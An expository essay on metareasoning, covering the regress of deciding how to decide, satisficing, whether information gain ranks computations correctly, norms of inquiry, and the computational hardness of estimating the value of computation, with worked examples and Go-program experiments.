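Some economists and philosophers suspect that an agent can never choose its thinking optimally, because each such choice raises another of the same kind. The argument has five steps:

1. Thinking before acting can improve a decision, but it uses time or other resources.
2. The agent must therefore choose which computations to run and when to stop.
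3. Making that choice well takes further computation, which also uses resources.
4. The agent must therefore choose how to do this further computation, which leads back to step 3, and so on without end.
5. A choice is fully optimal only if it takes account of everything the agent spends on making it. However many levels the agent considers, it leaves out the cost of reasoning at the highest one, so its choice is never fully optimal.

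In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) writes this regress in symbols. Let P be the original decision problem, and let F be the operation that turns any problem into the problem of how much to deliberate about it, given that deliberation uses resources. F(P) is then the problem of how much to deliberate about P, F(F(P)) is the problem of how much to deliberate about F(P), and so on. The metalevel problem of Hay and colleagues is an example of F(P), because it accounts for the resources used in each trial but not those used in working out the best policy.

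Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated, and sees no reason to expect the series P, F(P), F(F(P)), and so on to converge often. Conlisk still advises economists to stop at F(P), because it already captures the trade-off between better decisions and the cost of reaching them, and F(F(P)) seems "overly convoluted". This is sensible advice for building models, but it doesn't show that an agent who stops at F(P) has chosen well.

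### A regress that never settles

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) calls an endless regress of questions harmless if, from some level on, every level recommends the same choice. Mongin then gives an example in which the recommendations never stop changing.

Suppose a firm sets its output according to the wage rate, and pays programmers at the same rate to work out the best output. A rule that distinguishes more cases costs more to implement. Ignoring the programmers' pay, the firm should make 10 units when wages are high and 20 when they are low. Once their pay is counted, "always make 10" is better than this rule when wages are high, because it gives the same output for less money, and "always make 20" is better when wages are low. But choosing between these two simpler rules according to the wage is also a rule with two cases, so it has the same extra cost. A simpler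 rule is again better in each case, and the problem repeats at every further level.

The example is less damaging to optimizing than it looks. If all the one-case rules cost the same, the firm makes 10 units at high wages and 20 at low wages on every level, and only the method changes. Mongin notes that the regress would behave quite differently if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level. He presents the regress as an argument against optimizing, not as an impossibility theorem. An agent can end the regress by optimizing up to some level and then accepting the result, though Mongin admits that this may be very inefficient.

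### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way of choosing, now called *satisficing*, that doesn't require the agent to find the best option. The agent sets an *aspiration level*, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to answer each offer before seeing the next.

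Simon points out that this procedure spares the agent from estimating the cost of further information. It can also greatly shorten a search. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences of eight moves by each side. Simon looked only for ways to reach clearly won positions, and needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two test positions. Two positions are too few to show how well the method works in general.

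In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) defend satisficing rules as more than a low-effort substitute for optimizing. They judge a rule by how well it performs in its environment compared with other rules. If the agent knows every option, every possible outcome and all the probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. But if nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or the problem is too large to solve, there may be no known optimum, and a simple rule can outperform a complex one.

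Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, doubts that satisficing stops the regress. Someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one at the top of the price range. They also had to choose the thresholds, the order of the search and how to adjust the thresholds if no room meets them. Each of these choices can require more deliberation.

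A satisficing rule can be optimal, but only if somebody sets the right threshold. Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that waiting for each offer costs the seller $200. On average, a seller who accepts the first offer of at least $15,000 waits for two offers, sells for $17,500, and keeps $17,100. With a threshold of $18,000, the seller keeps $18,000 on average, and no other rule can do better in this market. With a threshold of $19,500, the seller waits for an average of 20 offers and keeps only $15,750.

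### Lipman's closed hierarchy

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tries to show that a limited agent can be consistently described as choosing optimally despite the regress. In one example, an agent can take $100 or a second option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Lipman represents the agent's logical uncertainty about whether the number is prime with several states of the world, only one of which is logically possible.

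The agent's options therefore include computing the answer as well as taking either payment. But the agent may not know how hard the computation is, so the model needs more states to represent that uncertainty. The agent may be able to reduce this uncertainty, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms, which adds more options. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a complete list of options, one that includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it.

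The finite levels may not include every procedure, because a procedure might begin with a computation from level 1, continue with one from level 2, and keep going up without end. Lipman therefore adds a level that combines all the finite ones, then further levels above it. Each procedure can produce only a limited number of different series of results, so it can draw on only a limited number of levels. A long enough hierarchy therefore contains every procedure, and further levels add nothing. The agent then takes whichever option on the complete list seems best to it.

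The proof assumes some limit on how many parts of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can address, though the limit can be infinite. It also assumes that adding options to the model doesn't change how the agent sees the existing ones. With stronger limits, such as a maximum number of steps and finitely many possible results for each computation, the ordinary levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough. These limits seem reasonable for a real machine with a deadline.

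Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, goes through this hierarchy. The proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however poor they are. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the number is prime, the second option is worth $80 on average, so the agent should take the $100 if it must act at once. Knowing the answer first would raise the average payoff to $140. A modern laptop can test a 500-digit number in a few seconds, but an agent that believes the test would take a month may not run it. This agent still chooses optimally by Lipman's standard, so the model removes the inconsistency without showing that the agent thinks well.

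### Dividing time between planning and solving

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, take a more practical approach. They ask how an agent should divide its time between planning how to solve a problem and actually solving it, which they call the *metareasoning-partition problem*. A medical program, for instance, might rearrange a belief network before calculating any probabilities. The total time is

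*t* = *t*<sub>m</sub> + *t*<sub>e</sub> + *t*<sub>mm</sub>,

where *t*<sub>m</sub> is the time for planning and *t*<sub>e</sub> the time for solving. The last term, *t*<sub>mm</sub>, is the time the agent takes to work out the division itself, which Horvitz and Breese treat as a small constant.

In the simplest case, the agent can't plan and only decides when to stop. After *t* seconds of solving, its answer is worth 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, and each second of delay subtracts *c*. If *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.04, the agent should stop after 9.2 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If *c* doubles to 0.08, it should stop after 2.2 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. An agent that still took 9.2 seconds would end up with −0.13, which is worse than not thinking. Horvitz and Breese assume that working out the stopping time takes 0.01 seconds, so this metareasoning gains much more value than the delay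 subtracts.

Now suppose the agent can plan, and that each second of planning raises *k* by an amount *l*. The agent needs an answer worth a fraction *f* of a perfect one, as soon as possible. Writing *L* for −ln(1 − *f*), the time for planning and solving is

*t*<sub>m</sub> + *L*/(*k* + *lt*<sub>m</sub>).

This is smallest when *t*<sub>m</sub> = (√(*lL*) − *k*)/*l*, as long as *lL* is greater than *k*². Otherwise the agent should start solving immediately. (The final formula in the paper misplaces an *l*, but the step before it gives this result.) With *k* at 0.1, the times in seconds are:

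| Quality needed (*f*) | Effect of planning (*l*) | Solving without planning | Best planning time | Solving after planning | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 23.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 23.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 |

Planning is worthwhile if it speeds up the solving enough and there is enough solving to do. The saving must also exceed *t*<sub>mm</sub>. If dividing the time takes 0.01 seconds, the agent gains in every case except the one with no saving, but if it takes one second, the agent gains only in the case that saves 6.6 seconds. The agent may have to do this analysis before it knows which case it is in. If all four cases were equally common, the analysis would save an average of 1.7 seconds compared with never planning, so it would be worth doing every time if it took less than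 that.

Horvitz and Breese stop the regress by solving the equations beforehand, so that the agent only has to fill in the numbers. If the numbers are right, improving the analysis could save at most the 0.01 seconds it takes. But somebody has to find out how fast the agent solves problems and how much planning helps, and the model leaves out that work.

### What the regress supports

It is easy to confuse three claims: that the regress is infinite, that perfect optimality is unattainable, and that metareasoning never pays.

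The regress is infinite because one can always ask whether a way of choosing was the best way to choose, but an agent doesn't have to answer all of these questions before it acts. Thorstad argues that each level is a well-posed problem and that they need not all be solved together. On many views, an agent faces only the first few levels, because it has no real options at the higher ones. Even if it did face higher levels, the best choice there might be to do nothing. People do stop at some level in daily life, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

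The regress partly supports the claim that perfect optimality is unattainable. An agent can't guarantee a perfect choice by optimizing one level after another, because it never examines its reasoning at the highest level. But it might still be running the bounded-optimal program for its machine without knowing it.

Complexity theory gives a separate reason to doubt that perfect choice is possible. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers agents that know how a signal arises but not how likely it is in each state of the world. For example, a regulator may know how a drug trial works without having a table of each result's probability for a safe drug and for a dangerous one. Liu proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can always choose the action with the highest expected utility unless one action is best in every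 state. This holds even with only two possible signals.

Liu's result is about a single algorithm that must work for every way of producing signals, so it doesn't show that any particular decision is hard. If the number of possible signals isn't too large, an agent that needs only a nearly optimal choice with high probability can also estimate the missing probabilities efficiently by simulation.

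The regress implies that the agent will leave some of its reasoning unexamined. Metareasoning can still be worthwhile, because 0.01 seconds of unexamined analysis can save 6.6 seconds of work.

### Choosing a rule once

A defender of optimizing can reply, as defenders of bounded optimality do, that an agent can choose a fixed rule once, in advance, and so spread the effort of choosing over many decisions. Suppose a dealer sells many houses in the market described earlier and uses a threshold of $15,000. If the dealer could learn from $2,000 of research that $18,000 is better, switching would gain $900 per house and recover the $2,000 with the third sale.

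But the dealer doesn't know how much the research will reveal before doing it, and so must still decide how much to spend on it. Trial and error might eventually lead to the right amount of deliberation, but Conlisk thinks this depends on delicate conditions. Similar problems must keep coming up, the best amount of deliberation must be the same for each, and the agent must find it.

A fixed rule can also become obsolete. If offers later fall to between $7,000 and $17,000, a dealer who keeps the $18,000 threshold will never sell another house. The dealer therefore has to check from time to time whether the rule still suits the market, and decide how often to check and how much effort to put into it.

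## Whether better beliefs point to the right computation

An agent that can't examine all of its reasoning needs a simple rule for choosing computations. One candidate is to run whichever computation will improve its beliefs most. The agent could follow this rule without knowing what the beliefs will be used for.

An agent can't use the rule to decide when to stop, since computing a binary digit of pi yields one bit whether knowing it is worth a great deal or nothing. But the rule might still rank computations correctly, so that an agent with time for only one would pick the best. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027) works out when the ranking is correct for procedures whose intermediate steps matter only through their effect on the final decision and the resources they use.

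### A task that rewards information

Suppose the agent's final task is to report a probability for each possible answer to a question. If it gave the true answer a probability of *q*, it loses −log *q*. This is the log score with the sign reversed. An agent that believes the probabilities are *p*<sub>*i*</sub> but reports *q*<sub>*i*</sub> expects to lose

−∑ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub> = −∑ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + ∑ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

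The first sum on the right is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which does not depend on what the agent reports. The second is never negative, and it is zero when the agent reports what it believes. So the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting honestly, and that loss equals the entropy of its beliefs.

After a computation, the agent has new beliefs, and its expected loss is their entropy. If the agent must report immediately after the computation, the computation's value is the current entropy minus the average entropy after it. This difference is the information gain, so myopic value equals information gain for this task. For example, a computation that will move a probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so it yields 0.28 bits of information and improves the expected score by 0.28.

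The equality holds for one step at a time, so even an agent that cares only about its beliefs has to plan ahead. Suppose the agent must report whether two unknown binary digits match, and each digit has an even chance of being 1. Working out one digit gives no information about whether they match, but working out both settles it. The agent can also run a rough check once, which moves the probability of a match to 0.8 or 0.2. With time for two computations, an agent that always takes the most informative next step starts with the rough check. It then has time to work out only one digit, which doesn't help, so it ends up with 0.28 bits of information instead of the 1 bit it would get from working out both digits.

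### Much information about little

Most decisions don't reward information in this way. Suppose an agent must answer two yes-or-no questions and has time to work out only one of them. This is Tuisov's counterexample, with money attached:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss from a wrong answer | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Information gained by working it out | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
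| Expected loss avoided by working it out | $0.01 | $0.10 |

The agent will guess wrong on the first question half the time, losing one cent on average. It will answer "no" to the second and be wrong a tenth of the time, losing ten cents on average. An agent that maximizes information gain works out the first question, so it saves an average of one cent when it could have saved ten.

In general, if *r* is the stake on the first question divided by the stake on the second, and *q* is the probability of "yes" on the second, the informative computation is worth *r*/(2*q*) times as much as the other. Cutting the first stake from two cents to a fifth of a cent lowers this fraction from a tenth to a hundredth without changing the information gains. Smaller stakes lower it further, so the computation the rule picks can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the other.

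Counting only information that bears on the agent's decision would not solve the problem here. The best decision consists of the right answer to each question, so both questions bear on it. The agent's mistake is to learn about them in the wrong order.

Even when stakes are equal, a computation can improve the agent's beliefs without improving its decision. Suppose there is a single question, only a correct answer counts, and the agent gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. A computation that will move this probability to either 0.8 or 1 yields 0.11 bits of information on average. It has no myopic value, because the agent will answer "yes" in both cases. When only the answer counts, a computation is worth the average increase in the probability of the most likely answer.

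### A limit in one direction

A weaker connection does survive. Let *L* be the largest possible loss, let *I* be the information gain, and suppose that losses are never negative and depend only on the agent's choice and the answer to the question at hand. Tuisov proves that

myopic value ≤ *L*√(*I*/2),

where *I* is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

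The proof measures how far a result moves the agent's beliefs as the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. The expected loss from the agent's best choice can't change by more than *L* times this distance. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this distance in terms of information, and averaging over the possible results gives the formula.

A computation that yields 0.02 nats, for instance, can't be worth more than a tenth of the largest loss. An agent that must act immediately afterwards can skip the computation without further analysis if running it would lower its payoff by more than that.

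The bound can rule out computations, but it doesn't rank them. In the two-question example, the bound is $0.60 for the first computation and $0.41 for the second, while their true values are $0.01 and $0.10.

It also doesn't cover steps whose benefit comes later. In the matching problem, neither digit gives any information about the answer on its own, so an agent that skipped both for that reason would never learn the answer.

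The condition on losses matters too. Suppose option A is equally likely to be $10 better than option B, $1 better, $1 worse or $10 worse. A computation can reveal whether A is in the group "$10 better or $1 worse" or the group "$1 better or $10 worse". In both groups A has a one-half chance of being better, so the agent learns nothing about which option is better. But it can take A in the first case and B in the second, and it gains $2.25 on average. The bound doesn't apply to information about which option is better, because the agent's loss also depends on how much better that option is.

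### When the stakes are unknown

An agent often doesn't know what it will use its beliefs for, and this gives the best defence of the rule. In the earlier choice between a sure payment of *b* and an option that pays 1 if a statement is true, working out a statement with probability *p* is worth the smaller of *p*(1 − *b*) and (1 − *p*)*b*. Now suppose the agent must decide whether to compute before it learns *b*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of computing is then

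*p*(1 − *p*)/2.

This is 0.125 for a statement with a probability of 0.5 and 0.045 for one with a probability of 0.1. The agent should work out the more uncertain statement first, as it would under the information rule.

Entropy is also an average of this kind. Weighting each payment *b* by 1/(*b*(1 − *b*)), instead of equally, makes the total value of computing −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the entropy in nats. The weight is 4 for a payment of 0.5 and about 101 for a payment of 0.01. Information gain therefore suits an agent that faces a wide mix of bets and cares most about those at long odds.

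So an agent that has no idea which of its beliefs will matter can reasonably choose computations by how much they would improve its beliefs. But once the agent knows that one mistake loses two cents and the other loses a dollar, it has no reason to average over stakes it won't face.

### Norms of belief and norms of inquiry

Alan Turing pointed out the same gap in 1950, in a passage that Icard quotes. A logical system permits many inferences at each step, and Turing thought that the choice among them makes a reasoner brilliant or "footling" but doesn't determine whether the reasoning is sound. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards for making that choice belong with the standards for belief.

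Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that *epistemic* norms, the familiar standards for belief and knowledge, can conflict with *zetetic* norms, the standards for inquiry. In Friedman's main example, someone in the window business wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and stands outside Grand Central Station counting for an hour. During that hour they could learn many things about the people walking past, or work out from memory whether they have jogged more than ten thousand miles in their life. To get the count right, they have to ignore nearly all of this.

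Two plausible norms then conflict. One is that a person who wants to figure something out ought to take the necessary means to doing so. The other is that a person with excellent evidence for a claim may always come to believe it. At some point during the hour, the first norm forbids the person from drawing conclusions about the passers-by, and the second permits it. If both are epistemic norms, the same judgment is both epistemically permitted and forbidden.

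One could avoid the contradiction by calling the first norm merely practical, but Friedman finds this unprincipled. People inquire in order to know things, so norms for inquiring well seem to be as much about knowledge as any others. Norms about fitting beliefs to evidence apply once people have the evidence, and Friedman sees no good reason for epistemology to cover that stage and leave out how people get the information they need.

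Friedman would rather give up the principle that people are always permitted to follow their evidence, and admits that this is awkward. Suppose a diner who should be working out their share of the bill eavesdrops instead and learns that someone at the next table had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. The diner now knows this. But if the diner wasn't epistemically permitted to form the belief, then either some knowledge is unjustified or people can have justified beliefs that they weren't permitted to form.

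### Judging the belief and judging the search

Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, replies that one set of norms applies to inquiry and the other to belief. If Sherlock Holmes starts watching a bird that is flying strangely outside the window while he is interviewing a murder witness, he is inquiring badly, but any well-supported belief he forms about the bird is still rational. These verdicts don't contradict each other. Thorstad also points out that leading defenders of evidence-based norms never meant them to cover inquiry. Richard Feldman wrote that evidentialism "doesn't address questions of how to conduct inquiry over periods of time".

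The same split is common in practical matters. In another of Thorstad's cases, a lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and immediately swims to the nearest one. A longer look would have shown that someone else was in more danger. The lifeguard picked the wrong swimmer but was right to choose quickly, since a slower method would have wasted time and improved the choice only slightly.

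Friedman anticipates this kind of reply and finds the result uncomfortable, because it would allow people to have beliefs that they weren't allowed to form. There seems to be little wrong with that, since a proof is no less correct if its author should have spent the time on something else.

But the reply works only for norms about which beliefs to have. Drawing a conclusion is an act that takes time, and an agent with limited time could use that time for other computations. A norm that always permits the agent to draw whatever conclusions its evidence supports is therefore a norm about how to spend time. Friedman seems right that we must reject such a norm, or at least weaken it to the claim that the conclusions would be well supported if the agent drew them.

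Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, later took the stronger position that norms of inquiry are practical, not epistemic. In one example, someone reading a philosophy book notices smoke outside the window. They should obviously investigate, whether or not they would learn more from the book. Thorstad also draws on Thomas Kelly's argument that a wish to go to heaven can be a person's reason for investigating whether God exists, but not the basis on which they believe it. Practical reasons therefore have a place in inquiry that they lack in belief. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, also holds that norms of inquiry are practical.

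On the other side, *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* argues that responding to evidence and gathering more of it don't differ in any important way, and that people criticize one another on epistemic grounds for gathering it badly. Alexandra Peláez makes a related point in a discussion of Thorstad's 2024 book that begins with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Someone wasting their time on a conspiracy theory can still investigate it well or badly, depending on how they choose sources and weigh counterevidence. Thorstad answers that an inquiry can be good of its kind even if the person shouldn't conduct it. That answer is enough for choosing computations, because a well-organized search for a proof can still be the wrong thing to do before a deadline.

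The book *Inquiry Under Bounds* starts from Simon's distinction between asking what to believe and asking how to determine what to believe. According to the Syndicate contributors, its view is that an inquiry is rational only if, given the person's information, nothing else they could do would be better, and that knowledge is one of the goods that count. This standard is similar to the value of computation but includes a broader range of goods.

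Z Quanbeck objects in the same discussion that almost nobody meets such a standard. People who read celebrity gossip could nearly always learn something more useful instead. Quanbeck would add a separate epistemic standard, by which a reliable inquiry into a trivial question is still rational in an important sense. Thorstad replies that separate standards could easily demand more sacrifice. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, and a requirement to learn as much as possible might oblige everyone to do the same. That requirement would amount to the information rule, which doesn't take into account what the learning is for. Quanbeck's standard needn't include that requirement, since it could assess how well people investigate a question without requiring them to investigate any.

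### What a belief-only standard can concede

Someone who thinks beliefs and goals are separate matters can accept much of this. They can admit that no standard for beliefs determines which computation to run next, as Garrabrant and colleagues do when they list decision rationality among the properties their algorithm lacks. They can also admit that an agent with excellent beliefs may have wasted its time getting them. Cao's *Evaluative Epistemic Norms* proposes a compromise along these lines, in which some norms of belief guide inquiry and need revision, while others serve only to assess the resulting beliefs.

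Given the computations an agent has already run, some probabilities are better than others, regardless of the agent's goals. The value of computation depends on these probabilities, so it can't replace the standard for judging them.

The defender has to give up the idea that an agent should have every belief it is in a position to have. The logical induction criterion includes a requirement of this sort, since an agent that meets it must, in the long run, assign accurate probabilities to the efficiently computable digits of pi, even if nobody will ever use them. This is harmless as a description of an ideal reasoner, but an agent with a deadline that tried to follow it would spend time on beliefs it doesn't need, just as the window counter would by studying the passers-by.

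Weighting each question's information gain by its stake does not fully fix the information rule. The weights account for how much a mistake matters, but entropy is a poor measure of how likely the agent is to make one. In the example with two questions, the weighted gains are 0.02 for the first and 0.47 for the second, which is the right order. But if the stake on the first question rises from two cents to thirty, its weighted gain is still only 0.30, so the agent works out the second question. This avoids an expected loss of ten cents, while working out the first would have avoided fifteen.

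To rank computations correctly in every case, the agent would have to score each belief by the payoff of the choice it leads to. The expected improvement in that score is the value of the computation. Weighting by stakes therefore takes some account of the agent's goals, but not enough to guarantee a correct ranking.

The weights could instead reflect importance that doesn't depend on the agent or its goals, such as how many other open questions an answer would help settle. This may be a sensible way to plan research with no particular use in view. But a lemma that helps prove fifty theorems may be irrelevant to a decision the agent has to make tomorrow.

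Thorstad treats the importance of a question as a non-epistemic reason for pursuing it. Friedman is more willing to call such reasons epistemic, but Friedman's principle starts with a question that someone wants to answer, and the examples leave out competing questions. Either way, the person has already chosen the question based on their goals before the norm applies. Calling the reasons epistemic or non-epistemic doesn't help an agent choose between two computations when it wants both results and has time for only one.

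## Whether the value of a computation can be estimated cheaply enough

An agent that ranks computations by how much they will improve its decision has to estimate that improvement without using up the time it is trying to save. The metalevel decision problem defines exactly which computation is best to choose. A computer can solve this problem almost instantly when there is one known option and one unknown option, but many other cases are much harder.

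### Three hard problems

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm study three choices that most agents with limited time would have to make, and prove that each is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

One choice is how to divide time between separate tasks. Suppose a newspaper company gets its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. The longer its routing program works on a city, the more money the company saves, and it knows exactly how much. With five hours, the company can save 2.5 by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4, so an extra hour changes the whole plan. The general problem is NP-hard even though nothing in it is uncertain. It becomes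 easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many programs save nothing during a set-up phase.

An agent may also have to choose which option to investigate. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at separate sites, or not dig at all, which has a utility of 1. Gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2, and an empty hole 0. The chance of finding gold is 1/8, and the chances of finding silver and copper are 1/2 each. Testing for silver takes three units of time, testing for either of the other metals takes two, and the robot has five. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Problems of this kind are NP-hard even if each option allows only one test with two possible results.

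The hardest choice is which questions to ask about a single unknown. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A mistake would destroy the robot, so it must be certain before it does anything but walk away. It can ask three questions:

- Is it inside a building? A "yes" means the gap is a staircase, but a staircase gives a "yes" only half the time.
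- Does a dropped object make a sound when it lands? A "yes" rules out a canyon and a "no" rules out a staircase. A hole can give either answer.
- Can it walk around the gap? A "yes" rules out a canyon. A "no" rules out nothing.

With time for one question, the robot should ask whether it is inside, for an expected utility of 1/3, since neither of the other questions can identify the gap on its own. With time for two, it should drop the object first. If it hears a sound, it should then ask whether it is inside. If it doesn't, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, while starting with any other question yields at most 1/3. So the best first step has no myopic value. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

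These results concern worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't mean them as an argument against metareasoning. They conclude that the policies decision theory directly recommends are not always feasible, and suggest looking for approximations and easier special cases. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that metareasoning can be done in polynomial time in one such case, where the agent can think only by running a fixed planning program that itself finishes in polynomial time. In general, though, Tuisov expects solving the exact equations for the value of computation to be about as hard as solving the original search problem.

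### The myopic shortcut

The simplest approximation is to value each computation as if it were the last. Suppose an agent can choose an option with a known value of 0.5 or an unknown option that has succeeded in three simulated trials and failed in one. If the agent initially considered every success rate equally likely, it now expects a rate of 4/6. Another failure would lower this only to 4/7, which is above 0.5. One more trial therefore can't change the agent's choice, so its myopic value is zero, and a myopic agent stops here however little computation a trial takes.

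Three failures in a row would lower the estimate to 4/9 and make the known option better by 1/18. The chance of this is 1/14, so a plan to run up to three trials, stopping at the first success, is worth about 0.004. The plan takes about 1.5 trials on average, so the agent should follow it if each trial reduces the payoff by 0.001. Learning the exact success rate would be worth about 0.021.

Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy continues computing whenever the myopic one does, so a myopic agent may stop too early but never too late.

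With many options, a myopic agent can stop much too early. Suppose it has 25 unknown options and again starts by considering every success rate equally likely for each. It tries them until one succeeds, which takes about two trials on average. That option's estimated success rate is now 2/3. A success on an untested option would only raise that option's estimate to 2/3 as well, and a failure on the leader would only lower its estimate to 1/2, the same as the untested options. No single trial can improve the choice, so the agent stops and takes the leader. On average, the best of 25 such options has a success rate of 0.96, but the agent would stop at 2/3 even if trials took almost no effort.

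### Looking further ahead at one option

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the *blinkered policy*. For each option, the agent calculates how much it could gain by running any number of trials on that option alone, with the value of the best other option fixed at its current estimate. It runs one trial on the option with the largest net gain, then repeats the calculation using the result. It stops and acts when no option offers a net gain.

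A blinkered agent keeps testing after its first success among 25 options. It can plan to try an untested option twice, stopping if the first trial fails. Two successes would raise that option's estimate to 3/4, which is 1/12 above the current best. This happens with probability 1/3, so the expected gain is about 0.028. The plan takes 1.5 trials on average, so it is worth following even when 0.01 is deducted per trial.

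The calculation stays small because each option involves the same problem, a choice between one option of known value and one of unknown value. At 0.001 per trial, the agent never needs to plan for more than 247 trials, which have about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures. Hay and colleagues solve this problem for 129 possible values of the known option. This requires a table of about four million numbers, which can be reused for any number of options. An exact solution for 25 options must track 50 counts, one of successes and one of failures for each option. Even with at most ten trials in total, there are about 75 billion possible combinations of these counts.

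The shortcut works only if trying one option gives no information about the others. A blinkered agent's estimate of a computation's value is then at least the myopic value and at most the dynamic value. But the estimate can be too low when the best plan switches between options.

An earlier example from Hay and colleagues shows how. The first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value lowers the payoff by 0.2. The third option has a known value. The table gives the improvement over acting at once:

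| Value of third option | Best plan that starts with the first | Best plan that starts with the second | Blinkered estimate for the first | Blinkered estimate for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The better starting point changes when the third option's value passes 0.4, so no fixed score for each option could rank these computations correctly.

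The blinkered agent makes the right first choice when the third option is worth 0 or 1, but not when it is worth 0.6. At 0.6, the best plan is to check the second option first and, if it is worth only 0.25, to check the first as well. The blinkered agent ignores this possible follow-up when it evaluates checking the second option. Checking the second option alone would lower its payoff, so it starts with the first and gains half as much as it could have.

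Economists study a similar problem, called Pandora's problem, in which someone pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. Martin Weitzman found an optimal policy in 1979 that does use a fixed score for each box, but his searcher has to open a box before taking it. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that the problem becomes NP-hard if the searcher may take a box unopened, as the agent in the three-option example may take an option without checking it. According to *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), the hard part is finding the right order in which to open the boxes, because the best stopping thresholds for any given order are easy to calculate.

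Both papers also give methods that get arbitrarily close to the optimal payoff in polynomial time, though the time can rise steeply as the required accuracy increases. Earlier methods guaranteed only about 80% of the optimum. So a problem can be NP-hard to solve exactly and still allow a guarantee of, say, 95%. The last 5% may not be worth the extra time an agent would have to spend on metareasoning.

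### Twenty-five options and a Go program

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered policy on simulated problems with 25 options, over a wide range of penalties per trial. They scored each policy by how far its final choice fell short of the best option, plus the total penalty for its trials, and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. The blinkered policy clearly outperformed the others. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty per trial fell, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice. UCB1, a standard rule for bandit problems, did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so it fell short partly because it tested the wrong options.

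The blinkered policy had an advantage in this test, because the success rates came from the same distribution that it assumed. A Go program has no such distribution for the value of its moves. For cases like this, Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on the value of further trials from the results so far. If the leading option has an average result of *x* and a rival has an average of *y* after *n* trials, another trial of the rival is worth at most about

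2(1 − *x*)/*n* × *e*<sup>−1.37*n*(*x* − *y*)²</sup>.

The limit falls quickly as evidence against the rival accumulates. If the leader averages 0.6 and the rival averages 0.5, the limit is about 0.002 after 100 trials of the rival and about 250 times lower after 400. In a second test, with 25 options, each rule had a fixed budget between 200 and 2,000 trials. UCB1 did considerably worse at every budget than rules that used limits of this kind.

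They then used the limit in Pachi, one of the strong Go programs of the time, on a 9×9 board. The modified program used the limit to decide which of its immediate moves to simulate. Deeper in the tree, where the aim is to evaluate a position rather than choose a move, it kept the original UCT engine's bandit rule. It also stopped simulating early when the limit fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

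In matches of 1,000 games, with the threshold at one in a million, the modified program did best at 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64% of its games against the UCT engine. Its advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early then led to poorly chosen moves, and with more, because the saved simulations added less to later moves.

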